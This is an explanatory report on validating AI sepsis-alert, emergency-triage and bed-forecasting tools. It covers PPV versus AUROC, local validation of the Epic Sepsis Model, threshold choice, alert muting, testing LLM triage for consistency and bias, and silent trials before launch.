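# Validation, Human Confirmation and Conservative Thresholds as Safeguards for AI Triage and Capacity Tools

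## What the tools predict and where the safeguards act

Hospitals and public services often have too few staff or beds for the people who need help, and many now use predictive software to decide who comes first. A triage tool estimates how urgent or risky a case is. A capacity tool estimates future demand so that managers can have beds and staff ready. Both make mistakes, which can leave a very sick person in a waiting room or send an investigator to a family that did not need one.

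The main safeguards are validation, human confirmation and conservative thresholds. Validation means testing the tool against known outcomes before and after launch. This includes checking its calibration, that is, whether about 20 of every 100 cases given a 20% risk have the outcome. Human confirmation means that a named person must accept, change or reject the tool's recommendation before it takes effect. A conservative threshold is an alert cut-off that the organisation sets with a margin for error to guard against the more harmful kind of mistake.

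### Three tools

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want to detect it early. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US medical-records company Epic Systems, is an early-warning score for sepsis. Its second version uses 66 features of a patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to company figures, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Other early-warning scores cover deterioration from any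 cause. For example, eCARTv5 predicts transfer to intensive care or death within the next 24 hours (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025).

Emergency department nurses have to judge how long each new arrival can safely wait. In the US they usually use a five-level scale, with 1 the most urgent. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests the level. It uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will need critical care or die in hospital, will need emergency surgery, or will need admission. If either of the first two probabilities is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the suggestion and the reasons for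 it within seconds and is free to choose another level. After three emergency departments adopted the tool, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and some of its authors work for the parent company of the tool's vendor, but it gives a sense of how much such a tool can change patients' priority.

Bed managers have to find beds for the whole evening, so knowing that one patient has a 70% chance of admission is of little use to them. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a forecast built for University College London Hospitals that combines the admission probabilities of everyone in the emergency department and allows for people who have yet to arrive. Four times a day, the system emails bed planners a forecast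 for the next four and eight hours. Over 97 test days, the eight-hour forecast made at 16:00 was off by 4.0 admissions on average, compared with 6.5 for the usual six-week rolling average. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes a national tool that predicts emergency admissions by age group three weeks ahead, so that managers can move resources to planned operations when emergency demand is low. Fifty health service organisations were using it by December 2025, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* (2025).

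### From data to outcome

Using a model to detect sepsis involves several steps, from patient data to outcome, and any of them can fail. Suppose a patient comes in with a fever. Nurses record vital signs, the laboratory returns blood results, and the model turns these data into a risk score. The hospital has already chosen an alert threshold, perhaps 25, the value Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When the score reaches 25, an alert appears on a clinician's screen. The clinician decides whether sepsis is plausible and, if so, takes cultures and starts antibiotics, after which the patient may or may not recover.

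The process can fail at the start. The Epic model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, and the developer advises ignoring them. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour. No later step can make the tool flag those patients in time.

An urgency recommendation follows nearly the same chain, except that several thresholds sort patients into levels and every patient gets a recommendation. A bed forecast goes to a planner, who decides how many beds to prepare, and involves no alert about any individual. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) finds the same structure outside hospitals, in child-welfare hotline screening and the allocation of scarce housing assistance. In both, an algorithm scores people, an alert or message prompts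 somebody to act, and limited capacity helps determine who gets the service.

### One month at one hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 encounters (visits or stays) a month, and the patient develops sepsis in 300 of them, or 3%. In setting A, the hospital sets its threshold so that the tool flags 60% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the others.

| Setting A | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
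|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 970 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,730 | 8,850 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the tool flags, is 180 / 300, or 60%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, is 8,730 / 9,700, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 180 / 1,150, or about 16%. Sensitivity and specificity describe how the tool performs given the patient's true condition. A nurse who has just received an alert knows that the tool flagged the patient but not whether the patient is a true case, so PPV is the relevant measure.

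All three numbers change when the threshold moves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the tool's ranking across every possible threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

Setting A is invented, but it is close to a real case. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%. Its AUROC was 0.86.

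### Why most alerts are false

An AUROC of 0.86 sounds good, and a PPV of 14.5% sounds terrible. They describe the same tool on the same patients. The link between them is how rare the outcome is, usually called its prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For setting A, the PPV is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.097), or 0.157. It is low because the second term in the denominator, the false alerts, is much larger than the first. The tool wrongly flags only 10% of patients without sepsis, but there are 9,700 of them, so it produces 970 false alerts and only 180 true ones. If 20% of encounters involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,200 true alerts and 800 false ones, a PPV of 60%. At 3%, with sensitivity held at 60%, the hospital would need a specificity of about 98% for half its alerts to be true.

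The AUROC cannot reflect any of this, because it is based on comparing one case with one non-case at a time, however many of each there are. An AUROC of 0.86 means that a true case ranks above 86% of the non-cases on average. In a month with 9,700 non-cases, an average of about 1,360 would still rank above a true case.

Wong and colleagues saw this effect when they compared four US health systems, each at the threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUROC 0.92) and less well at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). Yet the PPV was 20% at MetroHealth and 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients they analysed.

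Alerts with a PPV of 16% can still be useful. A flagged patient in setting A is about five times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, and the risk among unflagged patients falls to 1.4%. Whether five or six false alerts for each true one is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alert.

The number of false alerts for each true one also depends on how one counts alerts. Setting A counts each encounter once, but a tool that recalculates every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of scores in a single stay. Tuttle and colleagues therefore analyzed the same hospital stays a second way. For each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. In this analysis, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell to 0.62. Setting A is a fair guide to how many patients a tool will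 flag, but it may badly understate how many alerts staff will see.

### What each safeguard can stop

Validation checks the first part of the chain, from the data to the score, and the results that a given threshold would produce. By comparing scores with what happened to its own patients, a hospital can find that the tool ranks them poorly or misses more cases than the vendor promised. Validation cannot catch errors in individual cases, so a tool that performs exactly as its validation predicted in setting A still misses 120 people a month. It also cannot detect misses that the definition of the outcome excludes. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not be counted as a miss.

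The threshold determines which scores trigger an alert. Lowering it catches some of the 120 missed cases but adds false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. Which direction is conservative depends on the harm each kind of error causes. With sepsis, a missed patient may die, while a false alert may take a few minutes of a nurse's time. This argues for a low threshold, at least until there are more false alerts than the staff can handle. In child-welfare screening, a false flag can itself harm a family, so the conservative direction is less obvious. No threshold can correct a score that ranks patients badly. In half of the Boston hospital stays, the score never rose above 3, so a threshold low enough to catch a septic patient with a score of 2 would have flagged at least half of all patients.

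Human confirmation takes place after an alert and before anyone acts on it. A nurse who examines the 1,150 flagged patients can prevent many of the 970 false alerts from leading to unnecessary antibiotics. Wong and colleagues suggest bedside nurse screens or team huddles for this step. Confirmation cannot help the 120 missed patients, because they triggered no alert. They depend on ordinary clinical attention, and they are worse off if the hospital lets its staff rely on the tool and become less watchful.

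At the triage desk, by contrast, the nurse sees a recommendation for every patient and can correct both under-triage (giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition warrants) and over-triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29% among AI triage tools for primary care. A bed planner who receives a forecast of 14 admissions has no patient to examine and can only compare the forecast with experience and the state of the wards. In all these settings, the safeguard is only as good as the reviewer's attention, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

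None of these safeguards covers the last step, whether the action taken improves the patient's outcome. An alert can be right and the nurse can agree with it, yet the patient may be no better off, for instance because a doctor had already ordered the antibiotics. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) describes hospital rapid response systems as having two parts, one that detects patients at risk and one that gets help to them. A prediction tool belongs to the first part. Better detection does little for patients if the response team is busy elsewhere.

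### When help for one patient comes from another

A wrong diagnostic test result mostly harms the person tested. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes triage as setting priorities, partly according to the service's capacity, rather than establishing a diagnosis. Because moving one patient up the queue moves others down, a triage error can also affect other patients.

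In Setting A, suppose the hospital's response team has time to visit only 575 of the 1,150 flagged patients and sees them in the order they are flagged. On average, it will reach 90 of the 180 who have sepsis and spend its other 485 visits on patients who do not. The false alerts waste time and also take visits away from septic patients whom the tool correctly flagged. Chan and colleagues call this effect cannibalization, and they show that when capacity is short, using the model with the higher AUROC can mean that fewer of the people who need help receive it.

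Predictions can be used in a similar way to manage beds. Admitted patients often wait hours in the emergency department for a ward bed, occupying beds that new arrivals need. Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, simulated a department that uses predictions to request ward beds before doctors make the final decision to admit. Average waits for a ward bed fell by 30–70%, but some prepared beds stood empty for a while, and another patient may need a bed that is being held empty.

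Waiting can itself do harm. The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) compared patients who spent 12 hours in an emergency department with those who spent two. For 20-year-olds, the odds of dying within 30 days of discharge were 4.6 times higher after the longer stay. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine uses a rate of one additional death for every 72 patients who spend 8 to 12 hours in the department before admission. It applied that rate to the 1,141,944 people who waited 12 hours or more for a ward bed in 2025 and estimated 15,860 excess deaths. Both figures rest on associations, and patients who wait longest may differ from the rest in ways the statistics do not capture, so the harm from delay could be smaller.

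Even so, the delay that the safeguards cause must also be counted against them. If confirming an alert takes two minutes, confirming the 1,150 flagged encounters in setting A takes about 38 hours a month from the same nurses and doctors who are working through the queue.

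## Testing the tool on the hospital's own records

Whether those 38 hours are worthwhile depends on how well the tool performs in the hospital that will use it. Local validation tests this by comparing the tool's scores with what happened to the hospital's own past patients. Wong and colleagues note that US health systems commonly start using sepsis tools without it. The Epic Sepsis Model shows what these health systems may be missing, because outside researchers have tested both of its versions and have disagreed with Epic about how to test them.

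### The first version of the Epic model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's fact sheet gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 past stays in their own hospital, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

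Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes a company statement that called the set-up hypothetical and the threshold low. Epic said such a threshold suits "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net", while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alerts.

This reply is weaker than it seems. A higher threshold would have cut the false alerts, but it would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The threshold was also not very hypothetical. It was within Epic's recommended range, and Karandeep Singh, who headed the health system's Clinical Intelligence Committee, says in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the hospital used a threshold of 6 for its inpatients.

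Epic had a stronger argument about the model's purpose. The company said the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and that it would probably have found 183 of them in this study. The Michigan researchers had reported the same result as a weakness, because those 183 patients, who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time, made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. Both descriptions are accurate. Staff would have had to look into 6,971 flagged stays to find those 183 patients, or 38 stays for each one.

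Later tests of version 1 mostly confirmed the Michigan result. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. A meta-analysis of Epic's tools found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of version 2, which Epic released in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

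### Fixing the action and the outcome

The two sides disagreed about the threshold partly because they had different users in mind. A local validation should therefore begin with a decision about what an alert should prompt someone to do. The action should be specific enough to test, such as "a ward nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes" rather than "clinicians know about the risk sooner".

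The action an alert prompts determines how far ahead the tool has to look and how many false alerts are tolerable. For version 2, Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one that began at any later time in the stay. The second figure is relevant if the action is to put the patient on a watchlist, but it is less useful to a nurse who has to decide whether to call a doctor now.

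The next step is to define the outcome. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so researchers identify it from combinations of events in the record, and several combinations are in use. One of the Michigan study's authors later said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and the author considered Epic's reliance on billing codes imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

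Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of sepsis definition matters. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from their own health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, then ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing clinicians the scores. They evaluated the scores against three definitions. Sepsis-3, which they used to train the model, is the usual choice in research. SEP-1 is the basis of US hospital quality reporting. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction. The PPV and warning time in the table are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

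| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were more often right under Sepsis-3, largely because more than twice as many patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The warning time varies because each definition times sepsis from a different event. A hospital that wants earlier antibiotics should choose a definition that times sepsis from when the patient becomes ill. It should then have someone read a sample of records, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35, to see whether the computer's labels make sense.

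### Clues that a clinician already suspects sepsis

A model based only on whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture would have an excellent AUROC for sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires a culture, so every septic patient would eventually get the top score, and most other patients never would. But the model would be useless, because the doctor who ordered the culture already suspected an infection.

Real models can contain weaker versions of the same flaw. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* distinguishes two. Incorporation bias arises when an input is also part of the definition of the outcome, as when version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. Diagnostic suspicion bias is harder to spot. Clinicians order certain tests only when they are worried, so the model can use the mere presence of a lactate result, even a normal one, as a sign that someone suspected sepsis.

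A hospital can delete such inputs from a model it builds, but usually not from one it buys, and version 2 still uses medications and procedures as inputs. A hospital that buys the tool can instead discard every score produced after clinicians first acted on their suspicion, and measure performance on the rest.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of version 1 of the model on 77,000 hospitalised adults. When the researchers used scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Most of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that reflected what doctors were already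 doing.

Version 2 does much better on this check. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 in each health system. When the model was right, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the system. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under Sepsis-3 when they kept only the scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate order. The model's precision also rose, which suggests that the remaining patients were sicker and more alike, so a leak may not explain the whole drop. A hospital whose doctors order lactate early should still run this check on its own records.

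The results of Wong and colleagues may overstate the model's accuracy because the alerts were live in all four systems. An alert may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. The researchers saw no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, but only a trial that hides the scores from clinicians would remove the problem.

### Setting the pass criteria in advance

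A hospital can get many different results from one set of scores because it can choose among several definitions of sepsis, several time horizons and a hundred thresholds. A manager who has already paid for the tool can nearly always find a combination that makes it look good. The remedy is to write down the criteria before anyone sees the results. Dutta and colleagues decided beforehand to report the model at a threshold with a sensitivity of at least 80%, at one with a PPV of at least 15%, and at one that balanced sensitivity and specificity. They also calculated how many encounters they would need.

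The hypothetical hospital in setting A might require the tool to catch more than half of septic patients before clinicians order any cultures, lactate or antibiotics, at a threshold that flags no more than 1,200 encounters a month. The whole 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, would also have to lie above 50%. If the tool catches 180 of the 300 septic patients in one month, its sensitivity is 60%, with an interval from about 54% to 66%, and it passes.

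Suppose that 30 of those 300 patients were on the surgical wards and that the tool caught 18 of them. The sensitivity is again 60%, but the interval runs from about 42% to 78%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the tool is good enough for surgical patients. It would need about ten months of records to estimate the sensitivity for surgical patients as precisely as the overall figure.

For more complicated measures such as the AUROC, researchers usually calculate the confidence interval by bootstrapping. They randomly draw a new sample of encounters from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Dutta and colleagues also accounted for patients who came in more than once, since five stays by one person provide less information than five stays by five people.

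### Testing by subgroup and by ward

A tool can perform well overall but badly for some groups. Tuttle and colleagues, who tested version 2 in the Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, compared results by age at the same threshold of 25. Among patients over 69, the model flagged about a third of those who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but caught only 35% of those with it. Only 54 patients in this younger group had sepsis, and the model caught 19 of them, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 24% to 49%. Differences by sex and race were smaller. Wong and colleagues also checked age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group.

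Differences between hospital units can be at least as large. Dutta and colleagues found that the score's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Ranking patients by risk is harder in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill.

Their figures also give a reason to distrust the headline AUROC of 0.89. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the overall result probably reflects the easier task of telling patients who went home from patients who had to stay. The lower number is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts for its inpatients.

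### Why a cut-off cannot be copied

The comparison of four health systems by Wong and colleagues, each at the score that caught 60% of its septic patients, covered 227,091 encounters.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
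| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began in the first hour, before a blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This is a clear improvement on version 1, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14% in the same four systems. But the cut-offs vary widely between systems. Michigan has to lower its cut-off to 14 to catch 60% of its septic patients, so if it used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer, perhaps far fewer. If MetroHealth used Michigan's 14, it would catch more of its septic patients but also have more false alerts than necessary.

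The main reason is that the score is not a probability, so a 30 in Cleveland and a 30 in Ann Arbor need not mean the same risk. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients before launch, so the four were in effect running slightly different models. Michigan and Oregon, both specialist referral centres, also had more patients whose sepsis developed during their stay. Wong and colleagues think the model detects these cases, which are often more complicated, less well than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

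The last row of the table also matters because the 60% refers only to the cases the researchers kept. If the excluded cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory.

A narrow confidence interval at one hospital does not show how well a tool will perform at another. The interval for the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.83 at Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth. Figures from vendors other than Epic can also fail to hold up at new hospitals. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a children's sepsis model performed worse at two emergency departments than the vendor had reported, once the researchers accounted for the actual threshold and the timing of the alerts.

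Even within one health system, a single threshold may not suit all patients. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was 9 across all encounters but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

Researchers can evaluate the tool once per hospital stay (encounter-level testing) or evaluate each score as it arrives (prediction-level testing). In the Tufts hospitals, switching from encounter-level to prediction-level testing lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5% to about 4%.

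Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to hindsight. For septic patients, their encounter-level test used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. A researcher can identify those hours afterwards, but a nurse on shift does not know that they have started. The test also left out any false alerts that septic patients triggered on earlier days. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

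Other researchers have found a smaller gap. The prediction-level AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 in the four health systems with a 12-hour horizon, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with an eight-hour horizon. Those hospitals had tuned or trained the model on their own patients, while the Tufts hospitals ran the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also left out the first two hours of each stay, calculated the AUROC separately for each later hour and averaged the results, which probably made the test harder. So 0.62 is not a fixed property of the model, though the change was in the same direction everywhere.

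The warnings were also inconsistent. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of septic patients in the four systems, only 25% to 44% of individual scores from the last four hours before sepsis exceeded the cut-off.

### Muting repeat alerts

A patient above the threshold can trigger repeated alerts, so many hospitals mute the tool for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this. In their simulation, muting the tool for eight hours after each alert substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

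Tuttle and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute, and the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An invented case shows why. A woman arrives at 08:00 with a fever and a fast pulse, and at 08:30 the tool raises an alert. A nurse examines her, finds nothing alarming and dismisses the alert. At 14:00 her blood pressure starts to fall and her score climbs well past its morning level, but the mute blocks any new alert until 16:30, by which time she has sepsis.

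The timing in the Tufts data makes such cases likely. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. The patients most likely to set off an early alert are also the most likely to need a later one. Sepsis began within 12 hours of admission in 72% of cases, so an eight-hour mute that starts soon after arrival covers much of the period in which patients become septic.

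The two findings are compatible. Wong and colleagues found that muting saves a lot of work, and Tuttle and colleagues found that the surviving alerts hardly separated patients who were about to develop sepsis from the rest. The figure of 0.53 may overstate the danger, since a nurse who has examined a patient at 08:30 may well keep monitoring her afterwards. But a hospital that intends to mute alerts should include the muting rule in its validation and count the septic patients whose only timely alert fell in a silent period.

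### When the tool is a language model

Some newer triage tools use a large language model to read a free-text note about the patient and assign an urgency level, without calculating a risk score. The hospital still has to fix the action, the outcome and the pass criteria in advance. But there is no threshold to adjust, and a single level does not give an AUROC, so the main measure is the under-triage rate.

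Testing a triage tool requires a correct answer for each patient. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, used 236 real visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. Two senior nurses labelled each visit without seeing the original triage category or anything that happened later, and a third settled disagreements. With the categories grouped into three bands, a language model given a plain prompt under-triaged 1.7% of the patients and over-triaged 28.8%. A version that could look up the local guidelines and past cases reduced these rates to 1.3% and 12.7%. Because nurses can be wrong too, the researchers also checked the answers against what happened to the patients. Of the 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, the improved version had rated 124 as high urgency, and the nurses at the triage desk had rated 117 as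 high urgency.

An overall under-triage rate of 1% or 2% can hide dangerous errors, because few patients are in the most urgent group. If 1% of patients need immediate care and the tool under-triages all of them, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) therefore breaks down 10,030 cases by correct level and size of error. Under-triage was concentrated among level 1 patients. One system was nearly always off by a single level, while another put 45.1% of these patients at level 3 or a less urgent level.

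**Repeated runs.** A conventional model gives the same score for the same data, but a language model may not. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, running each case ten times per model. One model, o4-mini-high, was right on some runs and wrong on others in 44% of the cases, an inconsistency that a test with one run per case would have missed.

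Consistency does not prove safety, though. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 ten times on each of 50 telephone-triage scenarios. It was right every time on 28 and wrong every time on 12. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* describes a simulated patient for whom the tool listed a serious spinal cause but still chose level 2 instead of level 1 in all 20 runs. More runs will expose such an error but will not correct it.

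Kopka and colleagues found that taking a majority vote across repeated runs made almost no difference to accuracy, while taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised it by 4 percentage points. But most of the models' errors were over-triage, and only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so always picking the least urgent answer carried little risk of lowering accuracy in this test. The same rule would be reckless in an emergency department. Combining runs can also hide errors. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* counts a case as correct if the model agrees with the experts on two runs out of three. If the hospital runs the tool once per patient, a third of the patients whose cases the model gets right on only two runs would get the wrong answer.

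**Reworded cases.** A patient's urgency rating should not change when only the wording of the case does. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient descriptions to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more anxious, and gave them to ten physicians and five language models. On the original texts, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the physicians were 90.5% accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on the colourful versions.

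A rewrite may change the medical content by accident, so the researchers repeated the comparison on only those cases where the physicians' majority opinion had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. Newer models may well do better, but the test is easy to repeat on them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the model rates the same visit with no added description of the patient, with a favourable description and with an unfavourable one.

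For triage, the most worrying rewording is one in which the patient plays down their symptoms. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York collected 960 triage recommendations from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, and when the text minimised the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were almost 12 times as high, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The patient's race and gender made no significant difference. OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

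The limits of invented cases are the strongest reason to test a language model on the hospital's own notes. Janiszewski and colleagues, who work for the company that built ALLMTS, report that it chose the right course of action in 95% of 566 scenarios. The publisher of the triage guidelines that ALLMTS follows wrote those scenarios to test specific questions in them. On two sets of cases from other researchers, its accuracy was 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases had too little detail for a decision without another question to the caller, and notes from a busy triage desk may have the same gaps. Tests on real records tend to give more modest results. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes drawn from 228,104 children's emergency visits and asked which child was sicker. It chose correctly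 73% of the time.

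## Running the tool silently before launch

Even in a real emergency department, staff have had time to complete and correct the past notes used to test a tool. A live tool has to work with whatever is in the system when it runs. A silent trial, also called shadow mode, tests whether it can. The hospital runs the tool on live data to score patients as they arrive, but hides the scores from the staff who treat them.

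### What live data can reveal

Suppose a nurse takes blood at 09:00 and the laboratory files the result at 10:10. If the research database lists the result under 09:00, a test on old records gives the model the result 70 minutes earlier than it would be available in live use. The choice of patients can cause a similar error. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, warn about studies that exclude patients for reasons nobody could have known when the model ran, which might include an early discharge. They ran twelve models silently at Stanford Health Care in California and found that live performance differed from the estimates based on old records.

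The largest drop came from a difference in image file format. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether a child's swollen kidney will need surgery. On past images its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, the AUROC was 0.50, and the model flagged every one of 523 kidney scans. The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the researchers added age and side to the model, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. Then they noticed that the training images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

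Software can also stop working altogether. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an overloaded graphics processor shut down the tool for 14 days, during which the hospital took 3,610 X-rays.

A silent trial also shows when and where alerts would appear. The hospital in setting A would flag 1,150 encounters a month, or about 38 a day, but these may not be spread evenly. If a third came from the emergency department between 18:00 and 22:00, the nurses there would get about three new flagged patients an hour at their busiest time, plus any repeat alerts.

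Capacity tools can also be run silently. Over six months, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. The model made predictions for 1,052 heart admissions, which were stored where clinicians could not see them (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*).

A silent trial hides the tool's output from staff, so it cannot show whether they would ignore the alerts or rely on them too much. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026) therefore recommends a small workflow pilot after the silent phase, to check whether clinicians understand the output and to learn why they override it.

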